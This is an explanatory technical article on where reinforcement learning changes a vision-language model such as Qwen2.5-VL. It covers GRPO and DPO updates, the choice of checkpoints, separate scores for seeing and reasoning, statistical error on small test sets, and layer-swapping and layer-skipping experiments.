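# Locating what reinforcement learning changes inside a vision-language model

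## The parts of a vision-language model and what reinforcement learning does to them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually make one by joining an image-processing network to a language model and training the combination in stages. The last stage is now often reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to practice questions, and the training program adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Models that go through this stage tend to do better on questions about charts, diagrams and photographs.

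A vision-language model may score higher on a test after reinforcement learning for different reasons. It may extract more from the image, make better use of the same information, or be better at the algebra that comes afterwards. Several research groups have tried to find out which by comparing weights before and after training, reading facts out of intermediate layers, and moving layers from one version of a model to another.

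### The path from image to answer

Most of this work uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has roughly seven billion weights, is a convenient example, and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives its dimensions. Suppose a user gives the model a 448-by-448-pixel picture of a bar chart and asks which bar is tallest.

The vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (1,024 patches in this case) and represents each patch as a vector of 1,280 numbers. Thirty-two transformer layers then revise these vectors. In 28 of those layers, a patch exchanges information only with patches in its own window, which is at most eight patches wide and eight high. In the other four, it exchanges information with the whole image. The encoder outputs one feature vector per patch.

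The projector, a small two-layer network, then joins the vectors of every four neighbouring patches and converts the result into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. This turns the 1,024 patches into 256 vectors, called visual tokens. The model places them in its input "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026), where an embedding is the vector that stands for a word or a piece of a word. The language backbone therefore receives one sequence, with 256 positions for the chart and about a dozen for the question.

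The backbone has 28 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares the query of one position with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

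where d is the length of a key. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, and it holds most of the layer's weights. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. A running vector, the hidden state, thus passes up the stack at every position, and each layer adds something to it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, divide the stack into early layers (0 to 9), mid layers (10 to 18) and late layers (19 to 27).

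After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. A model trained to reason writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The encoder processes the picture only once, but attention can draw on the visual tokens again at each step.

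In Qwen2.5-VL and many similar models, the image enters the backbone at only one point. Qwen3-VL keeps the same three components but, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also feeds features from several encoder layers directly into corresponding layers of the backbone. A statement such as "layer 5 is where the image comes in" may therefore be true of one design but not another.

### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO

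Training after the initial large-scale stage often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. For an image I, a question q and a given answer y, the training program minimises

L = −log π(y | I, q)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Since that probability is a product over tokens, the effect is to make each next token of the given answer more likely. Researchers call the model before this stage the base model and the model after it the cold-start model, because it is the starting point for reinforcement learning. The result of the reinforcement learning stage is the RL model.

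The commonest reinforcement learning method in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. For each question the current model samples a group of answers, and a scorer gives each one a reward r. DeepSeekMath used a trained reward model as the scorer. Many later recipes use a simple check, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, its standing relative to the group:

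Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Take four sampled answers to the chart question, of which only one names the right bar. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
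|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

When all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this weakness. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact advantages also depend on convention. In the worked case, software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance would give +1.5 and −0.5.

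Training raises the probability of an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities, and its standard form adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer reads the chart correctly but then gets a subtraction wrong, the tokens for the correct reading receive the same negative advantage as those for the mistake. The reward therefore doesn't show whether perception or reasoning was at fault, and we can't predict from the method alone which part of the network it will change.

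Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a margin m that compares the current model π with a reference model:

m = log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]

The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This effect is strongest when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and it weakens as the margin m grows.

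Whether DPO is reinforcement learning is partly a matter of labels. Rafailov and colleagues present it as a way of doing without reinforcement learning. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, count it as reinforcement learning and use it for most of their experiments, so a comparison between studies has to check which method each one ran. *DeepSeekMath* offers a common formula. In SFT, DPO and GRPO alike, the update is a sum of terms of the form

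coefficient × ∇ log π(token)

where ∇ log π(token) is the gradient, a list stating for every weight how much a small nudge to it would change the log-probability of that token. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO it is essentially the advantage, and in DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. The methods differ, too, in where the answers come from: SFT uses a fixed dataset, DPO typically uses pairs collected before training, and GRPO uses answers that the model has just produced.

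### How a score on the answer reaches the weights

A check that marks an answer right or wrong has no slope, so the training program cannot differentiate it. It differentiates the log-probability of the tokens instead and multiplies the result by the advantage. That calculation runs backwards through the network. Writing h₂₇ for the output of the last layer and W for the weights of some layer ℓ, the chain rule gives

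∂log π/∂W = (∂log π/∂h₂₇) (∂h₂₇/∂h₂₆) ⋯ (∂hℓ₊₁/∂hℓ) (∂hℓ/∂W)

The gradient passes from layer 27 down to layer 0, through the 256 visual tokens into the projector, and then into the 32 layers of the encoder. Song and colleagues mapped the size of the gradient at the encoder's output. In the examples they show, the DPO gradient is concentrated on the part of the picture that the question is about, while the SFT gradient is more scattered.

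Developers can stop any part from learning by freezing it, which keeps its weights fixed during training. Researchers therefore don't need an experiment to tell whether a frozen encoder's weights changed. Gradients still pass through a frozen layer to trainable layers before it. The Qwen team froze the vision encoder during both SFT and DPO when it made Qwen2.5-VL. *Z-1* (2026), a training recipe for robot-control models, by default updates only the component that outputs movements.

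If no weights are frozen, almost every weight receives some gradient and changes slightly. Reinforcement learning then changes every layer, so we need a more specific question than whether it changed layer 12.

### Three meanings of "where did it change?"

Subtracting the weights before a training stage from the weights after it gives an update ΔW for each layer, and comparing these updates shows where the weights moved. This comparison requires no images or questions.

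A researcher can also look for where the computation changed by giving both versions of the model the same image and question and comparing their hidden states or attention weights layer by layer.

To find out which changes the improvement depends on, a researcher has to intervene, not just observe. For instance, they can copy some of the trained layers into the older model and see whether it improves too, or freeze those layers during training and see whether the improvement still appears.

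Attention can change in a layer whose parameters did not. Suppose someone edits only the parameters of layer 3 in the backbone, and the model's answer about the chart goes from wrong to right. At layer 20, the last position of the question divides its attention between two tokens, an image token for the tallest bar and a text token for a word. Before the edit, their scores are 0 and 1, which the softmax turns into attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The edit changes the hidden state at the bar's position, so its key at layer 20 matches the query better and its score rises to 1. Both attention weights become 0.50, so attention to the image at layer 20 nearly doubles even though that layer's parameters are unchanged.

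Only the weights in layer 3 changed, but the computation may have changed in any layer from 3 to 27, and the most visible change in an attention map would be at layer 20. Undoing the edit in layer 3 brings the wrong answer back, so the gain depends on that edit. To test whether the gain also depends on the attention shift, one would keep the edit, force the attention at layer 20 back to 0.27 and 0.73, and check the answer. If the answer is still right, the shift was only a by-product of the edit.

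Something close to this has happened in a real system. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a vision-language model with an added component, the action expert, that outputs robot movements. They trained one layer at a time and froze the rest. After they trained a single layer of the action expert, later, frozen layers gave more attention to action tokens and less to language, in a pattern resembling the result of full training. The attention maps cover one simulated task, and the resemblance was judged by eye. The learning signal also differs from GRPO's, because a separate scoring network guides which actions the robot tries and the model learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Neither point affects the basic observation that attention in the later layers changed while their weights stayed fixed.

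A model's computation can change even when its weights do not. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model that had not been trained with their reinforcement learning and added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of the backbone. Its accuracy at counting holes in pictures of a grid game rose from 28.89% to 33.89%. Conversely, a large weight update may have no effect on the questions one cares about. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, an update ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x, which is zero whenever x lies in the null space of ΔW.

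Li and colleagues study all three questions in related models and conclude that the most important changes are in the mid and late layers.

### Why the location matters

Knowing which part of a model reinforcement learning improves helps developers choose how to fix the model's errors. If it mainly improves reasoning, more of it will do little for a model that misreads axis labels, and the developer would do better to work on the encoder or the image data. Researchers still disagree about its effect on the encoder. Song and colleagues find that reinforcement learning improves the encoder more than SFT does, while Zhang and colleagues find no consistent improvement.

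Locating the change can also save computation and memory. A developer who knows that one layer is enough can skip the gradients and optimizer memory for most of the others. Jia and colleagues trained a single layer of π0.5, which holds 23.6 million weights, or 0.98% of those that full training updates. The robot's success rate was comparable to that of full training on all five simulated tasks.

Knowing where RL changed a model also helps in checking for unintended changes. Li and colleagues compute a vision score, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. They compared the cold-start and RL models from three published training recipes. Average benchmark accuracy rose in all three, but the vision score fell from 47 to 42 in one and from 40 to 35 in another, and rose from 44 to 50 in the third. The score can fall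 because the model's perception gets worse or because the model gets better at guessing answers without the image. Both changes are worth knowing about before release, but average benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal them.

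## Choosing checkpoints and scoring seeing and reasoning separately

To find out what reinforcement learning changed, a researcher needs the RL model and the exact cold-start model from which its training began. The base model is useful too, because it shows what SFT had already done. But comparing the RL model directly with the base model mixes the two stages:

RL − base = (cold-start − base) + (RL − cold-start)

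The difference between the base model and the final model combines the changes from the cold start and from reinforcement learning, which can have opposite signs. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tests it after each stage on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. The base model scored 63.5%, the cold-start model 58.0% and the model after GRPO, the reinforcement learning stage, 65.6%. The final model is only 2.1 points above the base model, although GRPO added 7.6. Comparing with the base model can also overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues compute a vision score for a recipe called OpenMMReasoner, which is 38 for the base model, 47 for the cold-start model and 42 for the RL model. The RL model scores 4 points above the base model, although the score fell by 5 during reinforcement learning.

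A model trained with reinforcement learning has to be compared with the specific cold-start model it started from, not just any cold-start model from the same project. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning from three cold-start models, whose average benchmark scores were 46.7, 49.2 and 49.4. Their final model started from the best of these and reached 54.3, a gain of 4.9 points. Comparing it with the weakest cold-start model would overstate the gain by 2.7 points.

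The "base" model in these studies is usually Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen team had already trained with SFT and DPO. The studies therefore measure what more training does to a model that has already been post-trained.

### The recipes with usable checkpoints

Li and colleagues surveyed 30 recipes for improving vision-language models with reinforcement learning, dated March to November 2025, and marked only eight as releasing all their checkpoints. Three of the eight (Perception-R1, APO and PAPO) have no cold-start stage, and two (Reason-RFT and Pixel Reasoner) train on vision tasks alone. Li and colleagues analysed the remaining three, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, which have a cold-start stage and combine vision tasks with mathematics.

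The survey also shows how narrow the field is. Twenty-eight of the 30 recipes start from a Qwen vision-language model, one of them from LLaVA as well. The exceptions are MM-Eureka, which starts from InternVL, and Skywork R1V, which starts from QwQ. All three recipes with usable checkpoints start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. They differ mainly in their training data, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ReVisual-R1*, and the developers of the other two describe:

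| Recipe | Cold-start examples | RL examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 874,000, with and without images | 74,000 | One stage, GSPO |
| MMR1 | 1.6 million, mostly mathematics | 15,000 | One stage, GRPO |
| ReVisual-R1 | 283,000, text only | 21,000 with images and 31,000 text only | Two stages, GRPO |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes and clips the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. The survey lists OpenMMReasoner under GRPO, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose GSPO for it after trying both from the same cold-start model. With 16 sampled answers per question, GSPO reached an average of 54.3 and GRPO 51.1.

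MMR1 changes which questions the model trains on. Leng and colleagues draw half of each batch at random and, for the other half, favour questions that the model gets right about half the time and answers in varied ways. They do this to get fewer questions whose sampled answers all earn the same reward.

ReVisual-R1's cold-start data contains no images. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples from two text datasets and two image datasets, and the text data helped more, even on questions with images. They suspected that the image data was too easy. When they gave a stronger model 100 problems sampled from one dataset of each kind, it solved 75% of the text problems, with responses averaging 8,208 tokens, and 96% of the image problems, with responses averaging 821 tokens.

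The ReVisual-R1 comparison also breaks the rule about immediate predecessors. After the cold start, the model's developers use reinforcement learning on image questions and then on text alone, freezing the vision encoder for the text stage. The study's code repository, *Frankenstein-Analysis* by xirui-li, pairs the cold-start checkpoint with the final one, so the comparison spans both stages. If the final model is worse at using images, the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

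The three recipes are also not independent of each other. OpenMMReasoner and MMR1 share a base model and some data, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues added MMR1's image-based mathematics problems to OpenMMReasoner's cold-start set. Agreement between the recipes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated models.

### Three scores in place of one

Li and colleagues give each checkpoint three scores. The image is I, the question is q, the correct answer is y and the model's answer is f. B is a black image the same size as I, and D is a text description of I. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over N questions.

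Vision = (1/N) Σ 1[f(I, q) = y and f(B, q) ≠ y]

Vision-to-reasoning = (1/N) Σ 1[f(I, q) = y and f(B, D, q) = y]

Reasoning = (1/N) Σ 1[f(q) = y]

A model gets a vision-to-reasoning point when it answers correctly both from the picture and from a description of the picture. The reasoning score is the model's accuracy on text problems.

The three scores also use different questions. The vision score uses the general questions in MathVista, and the vision-to-reasoning score uses the mathematical ones. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, one general question asks for the total volume of a measuring cup, and one mathematical question is a college physics problem about a spring. The reasoning score uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems without pictures.

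These are the results in percent, in the order base → cold-start → RL:

| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

Li and colleagues also averaged each model's accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks (MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and LogicVista). That average rises at both stages in all three recipes. The figures that Zhang, Wu and colleagues published for OpenMMReasoner average 45.9, 53.8 and 59.2 on the same four benchmarks. Those averages give no sign that its reasoning score stayed flat in the last stage.

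Li and colleagues found that neither vision nor reasoning improves at every stage in all three recipes, although MMR1's vision score and ReVisual-R1's reasoning score rise at both stages. Only the vision-to-reasoning score rises during reinforcement learning in all three, by 6, 8 and 3 points, and much of their argument about what reinforcement learning improves depends on this score.

A benchmark average can also rise for reasons that have little to do with seeing or reasoning. Leng and colleagues list MathVision, one of the four benchmarks in the average, among the sources of MMR1's cold-start data. If that data includes any of the test questions, part of the gain comes from memorization.

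### What else can move the vision score

The vision score is the number of questions a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with the black one.

Suppose a cold-start model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those 60 correctly with a black image too. Its vision score is 40. After reinforcement learning, it answers 62 correctly with the image and 25 of those with the black image, so its vision score falls to 37. The score fell even though accuracy rose, because the model got better at guessing without the image.

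A rise in the score can be just as misleading. Suppose training teaches the first model to reply that a black image is blank instead of guessing. It still answers 60 questions correctly with the real image but now only 10 with the black one, so its vision score rises from 40 to 50 even though its vision is unchanged.

Publishing both counts would remove most of the ambiguity, but Li and colleagues publish only the difference.

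### What else can move the vision-to-reasoning score

The vision-to-reasoning score is meant to measure how well a model uses what it sees in its reasoning, but a model can raise its score by getting better at mathematics alone.

Suppose a model reads the necessary facts off the diagram in 70 of 100 questions, and gets the mathematics right 60% of the time when it has the facts, whether from the diagram or from a description. It then answers 60 questions correctly from descriptions and 70 × 0.6 = 42 from images. If the format makes no difference to the mathematics, it gets those 42 right both ways, so its score is 42. If training raises its success at mathematics from 60% to 80% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 70 × 0.8 = 56. The model gains 14 points on a measure of the link between vision and reasoning, although it still misreads the same 30 diagrams.

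One remedy is to divide by the share of questions that the model answers correctly from descriptions. In this example that gives 42/60 before training and 56/80 after, which is 70% both times. Li and colleagues avoid such ratios because each checkpoint would then have its own set of questions in the denominator. Their worry is reasonable, since a model that improves at mathematics adds harder problems to its set, and these may come with harder diagrams. It is probably best to report how many questions the model answers correctly from both the image and the description, from only the image, from only the description, and from neither. Readers could then compute whichever measure they prefer.

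The score also depends on the descriptions. If a description leaves out the length of one side of a triangle, the model can lose the point however well it reads the diagram. Li and colleagues do not explain how they produced the descriptions.

Better mathematical reasoning could account for the gains in the table above, even for OpenMMReasoner, whose reasoning score was 78 both before and after reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the text reasoning of the same recipe on harder material, two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). The average score was 15.1 for the base model, 22.2 for the cold-start model and 29.4 for the RL model, so text reasoning on these tests did improve during reinforcement learning. MATH-500 may have been too easy to show the improvement, and the sample may also have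 been too small.

### How much a score on 100 questions can show

Li and colleagues give neither the number of questions behind each score nor error bars. By far the most likely number is 100, though the evidence is indirect. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so testing a model on all of them would give a score in steps of 0.2 points, but all 25 reasoning scores in the comparison of checkpoints and hybrid models are whole numbers. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because the paper gives benchmark results to a tenth of a point. A score of exactly 63% is possible only if the number of questions is a multiple of 100, and with 200 questions, about half the scores would end in .5.

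Any such test uses a sample of the questions one might have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how different. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 points. Roughly 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 40% to 60%.

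The difference between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone. If each score comes from its own sample of questions and has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), about 7 points, so a difference must reach about 14 points to stand out clearly from chance. The cold-start gains in reasoning for ReVisual-R1 (18 points) and OpenMMReasoner (15 points) do stand out clearly, because their standard errors are only slightly above 6 points. None of the nine changes during reinforcement learning comes close, the largest being MMR1's 8-point gain in vision-to-reasoning.

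This calculation is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions, as they presumably did here. Many questions will be easy enough for both models or too hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which model is better. Only the questions on which the models disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the RL model gets right and c the number that only the cold-start model gets right. Then the gain is (b − c)/N, and

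standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

OpenMMReasoner's vision-to-reasoning score rose from 55 to 61. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce those six points:

| Only the RL model right | Only the cold-start model right | Standard error of the gain | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 points | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.7 points | 0.18 |
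| 25 | 19 | 6.6 points | about 0.45 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which assumes that if neither model were better, each would be right on about half of the questions where they disagree. An RL model that gains six correct answers over its predecessor and loses none has very probably improved. If the models disagree on 44 questions, the same six-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49 questions, and the standard error would be the 7 points from the unpaired calculation.

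The paper contains only percentages, so running this test requires the checkpoints, which are public. Using all 500 problems in MATH-500 would also cut the standard error of a single reasoning score from 5 points to about 2. For now, the best evidence that the vision-to-reasoning gain is real is that it appears in all three recipes. This evidence is modest, because if gains and losses were equally likely, three independent recipes would all show a gain one time in eight. These recipes are also not fully independent, since all three share a base model and two share training data.

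Standard errors of this kind measure only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. They leave out the variation between training runs, which can be estimated only by training with the same recipe more than once. They also leave out mistakes in grading, which xirui-li's instructions assign to a GPT model.

### Two sets of scores for one recipe

Li and colleagues report very different scores for what appears to be the same cold-start model. In their comparison of checkpoints and hybrids, OpenMMReasoner's cold-start model scores 47 for vision, 55 for vision-to-reasoning and 78 for reasoning. In their experiment with freezing layers during training, the cold-start model scores 34, 21 and 26. The 52-point gap in reasoning is too large to be explained by sampling error.

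The likely reason is that these are different models. The model card for the released checkpoint, Hugging Face's *Frankenstein-IN*, has the same scores of 34, 21 and 26 and lists Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct as the base model. Li and colleagues evidently followed the OpenMMReasoner recipe with a smaller model for the freezing experiment. The paper cites OpenMMReasoner for both cold-start models and does not mention the change of size. In the code repository, xirui-li writes that all experiments use the 7B model, but the model card is the better guide because it describes this particular checkpoint and repeats its scores.

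The benchmark results are also consistent with there being two different models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured 74.8% on MathVista for their 7B cold-start model, while the one in the freezing experiment scored 46.5%. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 3B model that Leng and colleagues trained scored 58.0% after its cold start, and its untrained base scored 63.5%. The small cold-start model in the freezing experiment is therefore weak even for its size, perhaps because of how Li and colleagues trained or tested it.

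The freezing results come from a smaller and much weaker model than the one whose layers Li and colleagues mapped and copied, and it responded differently to reinforcement learning. With no layers frozen, the smaller model's vision-to-reasoning and reasoning scores each rose by 8 points, but its average on the three benchmarks reported for it (MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse) fell from 34.0 to 33.3. That average rose with every 7B recipe.

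## Finding what each layer does before reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues first map what each layer does in the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and use that map to interpret all their later results. If a comparison of checkpoints showed that reinforcement learning changed layer 22 of the backbone more than any other layer, for example, that could mean better vision or better reasoning, depending on what layer 22 did before training.

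Layer functions are mapped in the base model because a map of the RL-trained model would already include the changes it is meant to help locate. For example, if training had moved some visual processing into layer 22, a map of the trained model would label that layer visual without showing that its function had changed. The base model's map only helps, though, if the layers keep roughly the same functions during training.

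To find which layers handle vision, Li and colleagues swap the visual tokens of two images at one layer and check whether the answer changes. Reasoning has no tokens of its own to swap, so they remove one layer at a time and test the model on mathematics.

### Swapping visual tokens

The swapping method comes from Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*. It relies on the key-value cache. When the model reads the image and the question, the program stores the keys and values of every position at every layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer. The cache holds a separate record of the image for each of the 28 layers, and a researcher can alter one record while leaving the other 27 alone. The procedure is:

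1. Choose two images that differ in one attribute, and a question about that attribute.
2. Run the model on both images and keep both caches.
3. In the cache for the first image, replace the visual tokens' keys and values at layer k with those from the second image.
4. Let the model answer, and record whether the answer differs from its original one.
5. Repeat this for every layer and every pair of images.

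For N pairs, the result at each layer is

change rate at layer k = (1/N) Σ 1[answer after the swap at layer k ≠ original answer]

Suppose one image shows three cubes and another shows five. Given the first image, the model answers "three". It still answers "three" after a swap at layer 3, which counts as 0, but answers "five" after a swap at layer 12, which counts as 1. If the answer changes for 87 of 100 such pairs at layer 12 and for only two at layer 3, the model takes the number of cubes from the image mainly at layer 12.

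Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a cat holding a sign that reads "Language". After a swap at layer 24, the model still described a cat but gave the word as "vision". After a swap at layer 18, it described a dog but still gave the word as "Language".

Li and colleagues use the same four kinds of test as Shi and colleagues:

| Ability | Pair of images | What counts as a change |
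|---|---|---|
| Text reading | Different words on a blank background | The model reports different text |
| Counting | Computer-generated scenes with different numbers of an object | The model gives a different number |
| Grounding (drawing a box around an object) | The same object in different places on a clean background | The box matches the object's place in the other image |
| Recognition | A photograph containing an object, and a blank canvas | The model answers "No" when asked if the object is there |

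In the grounding test, a box passes if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, the ratio of shared to combined area is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, and the box passes. With a 40-pixel shift, the ratio is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the box fails.

These scoring rules differ, so a rate of 90% for one ability doesn't mean the same as 90% for another. The text test counts any change, even a garbled word, while the grounding test counts only a move to the right place. The recognition test swaps in a blank canvas, so it finds the layers where the model depends on the object being in the image, which may not be the layers where it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Comparing layers within one test is safer than comparing rates across tests.

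Li and colleagues' paper and code also describe the swap differently. In the paper, they replace the hidden states of the visual tokens at layer k and let the computation continue, which would carry the second image into every later layer. According to xirui-li's instructions, the code makes the swap in the key-value cache, as Shi and colleagues do. The code is probably the better guide to what they ran. If they did swap the cache, a peak at layer 12 can be attributed to that layer alone.

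### Skipping layers

Li and colleagues skip each layer of the base model in turn and measure the error rate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH-500. To skip a layer, they set the output of its attention and feed-forward parts to zero, so the hidden state passes through unchanged. The error rate rises most when they skip late layers.

The method follows *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper tested four versions of each: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained with reinforcement learning. The most important layers for mathematics were layer 23 in the Qwen versions and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama versions. Removing these layers cut accuracy by 60 to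 80%, and they were largely the same in all four versions of each model.

This is the best evidence that a map of the base model is still valid after reinforcement learning, and it probably applies to Qwen2.5-VL, because the Qwen team built that model's backbone from a Qwen2.5 language model. It does not show that reinforcement learning improves the model at layer 23, since a layer can be equally essential before and after training and contain none of the improvement.

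Skipping a layer can also cause damage that has nothing to do with reasoning. When Nepal and colleagues removed layer 1 from the Qwen models, the output became incoherent, which makes answers wrong on any task, not only mathematics. They therefore ran the same test on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where removing any one layer lowered the score by at most 10 to 30%. Li and colleagues report results only for mathematics, so they can't separate damage to reasoning from general damage.

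Even the TriviaQA comparison is imperfect, because its answers are short. Suppose that removing a layer makes the model choose a wrong token 1% of the time on any task, and that one wrong token spoils the answer. A five-token answer would then be correct 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but a 150-token solution only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰). The layer would look specialised for mathematics even though removing it causes the same error rate per token on every task. A non-mathematical task with long answers would be a better control.

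Nepal and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without layer 23. The problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The intact Qwen model correctly answers 5. Without layer 23, the model still works out that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute and still sets up the right steps, which are to divide 120 by 0.4 and convert to hours. But it makes two arithmetic errors, giving 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and then converting 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. The Llama model without layer 15 makes similar mistakes, giving 20/8 as 4. These layers may mostly help with calculation, in which case "reasoning layer" is too broad a name, but two examples can't settle the matter.

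Li and colleagues' version may also have cut answers short. They list a limit of 128 new tokens for their mapping experiments, whereas Nepal and colleagues allowed 8,000. Many solutions to competition problems don't fit into 128 tokens. The wrong solution to Joy's problem probably wouldn't either, since it has more than 110 words and many numbers. If the limit applied to the mathematics tests, some of the errors come from cut-off solutions, and a layer may look important because skipping it makes the model wordier.

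### The map, and a disagreement about text reading

Li and colleagues conclude that recognition happens mainly in the early layers, that text reading, grounding and counting need early to mid layers, and that reasoning is concentrated in the late layers. Shi and colleagues ran the swapping tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B too and published the peaks:

| Ability | Li and colleagues' region | Most sensitive layers in the earlier studies | Region of those layers |
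|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Early | 0 to 10 | Almost all early |
| Counting | Early to mid | 12 (87.4% of answers change) | Mid |
| Grounding | Early to mid | 18 (100%) | Mid |
| Text reading | Early to mid | 22 (92.8%) | Late |
| Mathematics in text | Late | 23 (Nepal and colleagues, text-only model) | Late |

The two studies agree on recognition, and broadly on counting and grounding, but not on text reading. Shi and colleagues find that text reading peaks at layer 22, which is well inside the late region and next to the layer that Nepal and colleagues found most important for mathematics.

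Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments supports the late location. They removed all visual tokens from a given layer onwards and tested the model on ordinary benchmarks:

| Layers that keep the visual tokens | Is an object present? (POPE) | Counting and spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–27 (all) | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
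| 0–23 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| 0–19 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| 0–15 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| 0–9 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

Without visual tokens in layers 20 to 23, the model can hardly read text or charts, although it still recognises objects as well as before. General damage can't explain that pattern, so the late layers do visual work as well as reasoning. If reinforcement learning changes layer 22, the location alone can't rule out that the model has become better at reading axis labels.

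The table also qualifies the claim that recognition happens in the early layers. When visual tokens are present only in those layers (0 to 9), the score for object presence falls to 37.1. Recognition is most sensitive to swaps in the early layers, but the model still needs the image in the mid layers.

Shi and colleagues write that each visual ability typically narrows down to two or three layers, but their results for counting are less clear-cut. They give the counting layers as 14 to 16 in one place and the peak as layer 12 in another, and swaps at twelve layers (10 to 17 and 20 to 23) changed some counting answers.

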